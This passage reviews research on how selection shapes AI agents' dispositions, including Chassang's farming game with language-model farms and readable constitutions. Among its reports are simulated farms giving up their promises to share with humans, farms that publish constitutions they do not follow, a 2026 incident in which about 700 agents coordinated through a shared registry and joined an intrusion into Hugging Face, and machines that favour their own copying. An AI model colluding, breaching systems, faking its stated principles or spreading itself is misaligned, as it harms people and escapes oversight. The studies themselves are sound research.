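These theorems assume that every agent responds to what it sees. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, also allows agents that take the same action whoever they meet. A visible disposition gains nothing from such an agent. In the fishing example, the person who subtracted half of the other's payoff would earn 15.75 against someone who always fishes with an effort of 4, while an unbiased person would earn 16.

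Fixed actions also weaken the stability of spite. When everyone has the stable degree of spite, each fishes with an effort of 4.17. An agent that always fishes at 4.17, without any preferences about others, earns exactly as much, so chance alone could make it common. If adapting to a counterpart lowers an agent's earnings even slightly, the fixed agent earns more than the spiteful ones. The only stable population is then one that always fishes at 4, as two people with no disposition would.

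The conclusion changes again when agents play several games. A fixed rule must specify a separate action for each game, while a single preference can guide an agent in all of them. DiGiovanni and his co-authors simulated ten agents that faced two versions of the investment game and mostly switched to the best response to a randomly chosen opponent. When each additional fixed action carried a large enough penalty, the population settled on adaptive agents that put the same weight on the other's payoff in both games. The weight was positive or negative depending on whether investment helped or harmed the other side. In one mixture, spite prevailed even though only about a tenth of the games involved strong harm and the rest involved weak benefits.

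The researchers got this result only by making each additional action at least 100 times as costly as the ability to adapt. They acknowledge that this may look unrealistic, but argue that learning and recognising many special cases is a recurring cost. An AI model that bargains over thousands of kinds of goods seems closer to this situation than a pricing rule for one product.

Penalties for complexity also make it harder for the secret handshake to spread. In the prisoner's dilemma with full observability, newcomers who recognise each other earn 1 more than defectors whenever two newcomers meet. If newcomers make up a share *x* of the population, their average gain is *x*. If their more complicated strategy lowers their payoff by *c* per encounter, their share shrinks unless *x* is already above *c*. An inefficient outcome can therefore survive a small group of newcomers, even though a larger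 group would take over.

### When agents choose their partners

Random pairing protects tough agents because flexible agents cannot avoid them. If agents in the $10 example could choose their partners, flexible agents would pair with each other and earn $5 each. Tough agents would be left with one another, earn nothing, and die out instead of settling at 40%.

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies populations in which no two agents would both prefer each other to their current partners. It looks for preferences that earn at least as much as any rival's at every population share. This test covers both resisting newcomers and growing from rarity, though a rival may tie. Ordinary self-interest can fail it because two selfish agents may get stuck in an inefficient outcome, such as mutual defection. Caring only about the pair's total payoff can fail too, because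 an agent with that preference is as content with $1 out of $10 as with $5, so others can exploit it.

Two combinations of these motives pass when preferences are visible. A *morally constrained selfish* agent wants a high payoff for itself, but values only outcomes that maximize the pair's total payoff. A *parochial efficient* agent wants a high total payoff, but only when its partner is its own kind.

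For the first kind, suppose no pair can make more than $10 in total, and some morally constrained agents get less than $5. Any two of them could leave their partners, produce the full $10 together, and flip a coin for the better role, which gives each $5 on average. In a stable outcome, morally constrained agents therefore get at least $5, and no rival can average more than $5.

When preferences are hidden, agents can see only labels, which may or may not reveal anything. A morally constrained agent may then stay with a bad partner, because a stranger with the right label could be of another kind and behave badly. A parochial agent has nothing to lose by leaving, since it places no value on a partnership with another kind. Wang and Wu prove that agents then pair only with others who carry the same label, and that play is efficient under every label that parochial agents might carry.

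In Dekel and colleagues' model, which pairs agents at random, hidden preferences could support only a Nash equilibrium of the material game. In Wang and Wu's model, agents choose their partners, and this lets a preference for efficiency survive without being seen. But Wang and Wu assume that finding a new partner takes no time or effort, and that the population reaches a stable set of pairs before selection changes it much. The first assumption may fail in a small market. For example, someone selling a folding bicycle in an office of 69 participants may have only one interested buyer, and so no other partner to switch to.

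### An economy of farming agents

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) is the most direct study of selection among AI agents with visible dispositions. It examines whether a population of AI agents would keep giving part of its output to people if doing so slowed the agents' growth.

Half the agents in Chassang's *farming game* grow barley and half grow hops. In each round, a barley farm meets a random hops farm, and they make beer if both agree to trade. Each farm then decides how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms die, and the survivors win the vacant places with probabilities proportional to their investment. Beer kept for expansion is therefore the material payoff. Farms that send beer to humans do not benefit each other, unlike the altruists in the investment game, so they get nothing back even if every farm shares.

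Each farm has a *constitution*, a short list of principles. A farm can read its partner's constitution before deciding whether to trade, so it can refuse selfish partners. Refusing them is tough in the sense used here, because the farm turns down trades that would leave it with more beer. Refusal works by depriving selfish farms of the beer they need to grow. Unlike a bargaining counterpart, these farms do not make concessions in response.

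Chassang first analyses a simplified version in which types are fixed:

- **Altruists** send a share *s* of their beer to humans and trade with everyone. Selfish farms trade just as often and invest all their beer, so they take over.
- **First-order enforcers** also share, but trade only with farms that share. Nobody checks whether a farm enforces this rule, so altruists do just as well as enforcers and can become common by chance. If *s* is 50%, selfish farms start to spread once more than half the population trades with everyone. Adding a rule to trade only with enforcers, and then a rule about that rule, does not help. The last rule on the list is always one that nobody enforces.
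- **Recursive enforcers** trade only with farms that are at least as strict as they are, including in this very rule. Dropping any part of the constitution is then a visible violation, and a rare newcomer that does so finds no partners outside its own kind.

A large population of recursive enforcers therefore resists newcomers. If selfish farms make up a share *u*, an enforcer invests (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*) on average and a selfish farm invests *u*. With *s* at 50%, enforcers win as long as selfish farms are less than a third of the population. But enforcers cannot spread when they are rare, because they refuse almost everyone they meet. They need to start with more than two thirds of the population.

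### Enforcement in a finite population

This imbalance matters when mutations keep occurring. Chassang considers a population of *N* farms in which one farm is replaced at a time, and rare mutations turn enforcers into selfish farms and selfish farms into enforcers with equal probability. A single selfish farm takes over from recursive enforcers with probability 1/(2 − *s*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>. A single enforcer takes over from selfish farms with probability ((1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*))<sup>*N*−1</sup>.

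With ten farms and *s* at 50%, these chances are about 2.6% and 0.005%. In the long run, the population is all selfish for about 512 times as long as it is all enforcers. Larger populations increase this ratio but make both takeovers much rarer. With 50 farms, a single selfish newcomer has about one chance in 400 million of taking over. For a large population with rare mutations, the formula therefore describes a very distant future, and enforcement could last a long time before then.

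*Pragmatic enforcers* avoid the imbalance by adjusting to how common they are. When they are a minority, they behave like selfish farms, trading with everyone and sharing nothing. Once they are a clear majority, they trade only with each other, and they begin to share only when they are even more common. If *s* is 50%, sharing must not begin until they make up at least two thirds of the population. They then invest at least as much as selfish farms do, however common they are. Chassang proves that, if mutations are rare and symmetric, the population spends at least half its time in the state where everyone is a pragmatic enforcer and shares with humans.

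### What the simulated farms did

Chassang then replaced the fixed types with 100 farms run by a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. In each round, every farm chose between two seeds, accepted or refused a trade, and decided how much of its beer to return to humans. Forty farms were then replaced, and each new farm inherited its parent's constitution.

Constitutions also changed within a farm's lifetime. In each round, every farm had a 25% chance of having one of its ten slots for principles rewritten from scratch based on its latest results. It then revised the whole document, with instructions to preserve existing information and add new observations. The constitution was the farm's only memory, so facts about which seeds grew well had to share limited space with principles about humans.

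All farms in a run started with the same constitution. The altruist's first principle was to return at least 50% of its beer. First-order enforcers also rejected partners not committed to returning at least 40%, and recursive enforcers further required partners to be selective in the same way. The pragmatic version differed from the theory because it had no instruction to stop sharing. Farms were to return 50% if their partner was committed to sharing and 30% otherwise, and to relax their trading rules whenever the population's average had fallen below 40%.

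The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 rounds.

| Initial constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Beer invested in expansion | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 14,645 | 99% |
| First-order enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 12,376 | 92% |
| Recursive enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 9,562 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 8,828 | 77% |

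Sharing declined in every treatment. Altruism eroded quickly, and enforcement slowed the decline. Over the last 20 rounds, the altruists and both kinds of unconditional enforcer returned only about 6% of their beer. Most constitutions did not become purely selfish. Promises to humans became weaker or more conditional, or were replaced by growth targets and notes about seeds. Many farms kept refusing trades after they had largely stopped sharing.

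Recursive enforcers sent humans a larger share than first-order enforcers did, but hardly more beer, because they refused so many trades. Pragmatic enforcers completed about as many trades as recursive ones and sent humans about 25% more beer. Their sharing also fell over time, but it stayed above that of the other groups.

Smaller models gave similar results. With Qwen3-8B, pragmatic enforcers again sent humans the most beer, and altruists sent the least. The same was true in single runs with GPT-5 mini, but the order of the two middle groups depended on how the simulation chose which principle to rewrite.

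Everyone had the disposition at the start of these runs, so they test how long it lasts, not whether it can spread when it is rare. They also do not separate the effects of selection from those of revision. Each slot had a 2.5% chance of being rewritten in a given round, so even without selection, only about 8% of lineages would go 100 rounds without rewriting the principle about sharing. Some of the decline may therefore reflect how quickly farms changed their constitutions. Chassang chose high rates of replacement and revision to reduce the computation the simulations needed.

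### What the enforcers owe to visible constitutions

Enforcement does nothing if farms cannot read each other's constitutions. Suppose enforcers can read a partner's constitution with probability *q* and accept anyone they cannot read. A rare selfish farm then completes a trade with probability 1 − *q* and invests all its beer, while an enforcer almost always trades but gives away a share *s* of its beer and invests the rest. The enforcers can keep selfish farms from spreading only if *q* is greater than *s*. (This extension is not in Chassang's paper.) For example, enforcers that give away half their beer would have to read more than half of their partners' constitutions. They could instead refuse everyone they cannot read, but they would then also refuse some of their fellow enforcers.

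The text must also describe what the farm will do. A farm that had a strict constitution but did not follow it would trade with every enforcer and keep all its beer, so it would spread even at *q* = 1. This kind of mimic also defeats the secret handshake. Chassang treats observability as the model's most important strong assumption. Outsiders would find it hard to check that Claude applies its published constitution to every important decision, and a full check might expose trade secrets. Chassang suggests that agents could respond to one another's observed choices instead.

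### Agents that learn from their own results

In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, by Leung, Turrini and colleagues, agents observe past choices. They play a prisoner's dilemma and learn by trial and error which partners to choose and when to cooperate, using *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring. No agent dies or reproduces, so a way of playing spreads when more agents learn that it earns them more.

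Each agent remembered only the last action it had seen from each of the others. When agents saw only their own games, exploitation was the most common outcome in a population of 30, although some agents learned to cooperate. When one randomly chosen agent also watched each game, more than 90% of games ended in mutual cooperation after about 17,000 episodes of training. In a population of 50, the figure was about 85% with one observer and above 90% with two.

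Most agents ended up copying whatever their partner was last seen doing, and many of the rest always cooperated. The copiers were essential because they punished defectors. When agents experimented more, too many became unconditional cooperators, and mutual cooperation stayed below 80%. A little information about behaviour was enough to support cooperation here, but agents could change partners and meet again many times.

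Selection can also act on how agents learn. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck et al., 2021) compares two rules for changing one's strategy. A selfish learner adopts a small change if that change raises its own payoff. Under fairness-mediated team learning, an agent accepts changes that raise the pair's total payoff when the two payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart.

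In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of simulations. When one of them used the team rule instead, they usually cooperated. Starting from mutual defection, the team learner begins to cooperate some of the time, depending on what the selfish learner does. This makes cooperation profitable for the selfish learner, so it adapts. Like Kolumbus and Nisan's agents, the selfish learner observes only the other player's behaviour, not its learning rule.

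McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rule with the higher payoff spread. The result depended on how many learning steps had passed when they measured payoffs. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning won. Between about 20 and 60 steps, whichever rule was already common stayed common. Beyond about 60, the team rule took over even when only one learner in a thousand used it at first. A developer who compared training methods using short tests could therefore favour selfish learning, even if the alternative would produce higher payoffs over a longer relationship.

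Both parts of the team rule were necessary. Learners that cared only about the total were exploited, and those that cared only about fairness often ended up with equal but low payoffs. The team rule has no advantage in games where selfish learners already reach an efficient outcome. In the *hero game*, two players do best when they choose different actions, but each prefers a different role. Selfish learners usually settle into fixed roles in which one always gets more, but their average payoff is as high as possible, so selection does not favor the fairer rule.

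### When all the copies share the same luck

Selection does not always favour the disposition with the highest average payoff. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model copies of an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards only one of these actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action multiply, and the rest disappear.

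Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the rest. A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of success, but if all copies do so, they all disappear the first time the environment rewards conduct. The lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies choose the task and the rest choose conduct, even though copies then succeed only 68% of the time on average. If every successful copy leaves three copies, this lineage grows by about 82% per generation in the long run. If 90% choose the task instead, copies succeed 74% of the time on average, but the lineage grows by only about 74% per generation.

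In this model, no counterpart observes an agent's disposition and adjusts to it, so the model does not test whether a visible disposition is an advantage. It does show that shared luck can change which disposition spreads. Shared luck could also affect whether toughness spreads, if a market change affected every copy of a bargaining model at once. The exact 80–20 result depends on all copies facing the same conditions and on unsuccessful copies leaving no descendants.

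Brennan and colleagues also compare agents with fixed goals to agents that learn. An agent that gives fixed positive weights to the task and to conduct will break the rule if the task becomes valuable enough, even where humans never reward breaking it. An agent that keeps count of what humans reward learns to match the human environment. They call this process *socialization*.

Later training can undo a learned disposition. Suppose an agent has seen conduct rewarded 90 times and the task 10 times, and chooses between them in proportion to those counts. If it then trains where only the task is rewarded, it takes 80 more rewards for the two to become equally likely. With ten times as much earlier experience, it would take 800. Violations rise well before that point. After the first 20 task rewards, the agent with less experience already chooses the task 25% of the time, up from 10%. An agent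 that forgets old experience changes faster. A built-in prohibition would prevent this change, but experience could not correct the prohibition if it were a mistake. The experiments in the paper used small neural networks, so they do not show that deployed language models learn this way.

### How selection acts on AI systems

Hammond and colleagues include selection pressures among seven risk factors for systems of many AI agents. These pressures come from training and from the people who deploy and use the agents, and they can produce undesirable dispositions, for example through competition. Payoff-monotonic selection, in which dispositions with higher payoffs spread faster, can describe some of this even when nothing literally reproduces. Heifetz and colleagues note that a successful disposition may spread through teaching or imitation, or its holders may take part in more interactions,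 just as a popular AI model handles more negotiations.

Developers, however, usually set the disposition of many agents at once. Suppose one developer supplies a share *x* of the agents in the $10 example, and all other agents are flexible. If the developer makes all its agents tough, they earn 7(1 − *x*) on average, as before. They earn more than the $5 they would get by staying flexible only if *x* is below about 29%. A developer with half the market would reduce its customers' average to $3.50. Toughness may therefore be a bad choice for a large supplier even when it would spread from a single newcomer.

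Developers also choose models for reasons other than what customers earn in negotiations, such as test scores, sales and safety. If the training reward is a model's profit in bargaining, as it was for Qwen3-8B in the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, training favours whatever raises that profit against the opponents used. A reward for being helpful to people could favour something else. Developers offer only a few models at a time and replace them often, so the population may never contain the full range of dispositions that the convergence theorem requires, or have time to converge.

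Users can favour the better bargainer only if they can tell which model it is. In Anthropic's classified market, the stronger model gained its owner less than $3 per item. Someone who makes a few sales could hardly tell that gain from luck, so users might instead choose a model by its price or reputation. Selection can also act on users. In Ao and Wu's model, people who want constrained AI become rarer.

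Agents can pass on parts of a disposition through text. Brennan and colleagues describe how, in the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents working on separate cybersecurity tasks turned an internal software registry into a shared message board. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents spread ideas, and Chassang points out that the reports do not suggest they made full copies of themselves. One agent passed on a mistaken belief about how its task was scored, and a later agent accepted it. Some agents judged the activity unethical and refused to join. Ideas spread this way when other agents find them useful or persuasive, and those ideas may not benefit any owner.

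Agents that revise their own instructions fit the usual models even less well, because those models assume that changes are rare and random. Chassang's farms changed their constitutions in every round, after seeing their latest results. Chassang also thinks that assuming equal mutation rates in both directions is probably too optimistic. There are far more ways to weaken a principle than to arrive at the same one again once it is gone.

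Selection could also favour AI that promotes its own copying. Hadfield and Koh summarise a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than ordinary ones, and buyers cannot perfectly tell the two apart. Prices then fail to direct resources to the machines that serve people. The mutants spread in every stable equilibrium, until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI and people consume nothing. As Chassang notes, humans remain in charge in that model. The farming game removes human control and leaves the agents to police one another. Chassang's agents can at least try to do so because they can read each other's constitutions, whereas the buyers cannot reliably identify the mutants.
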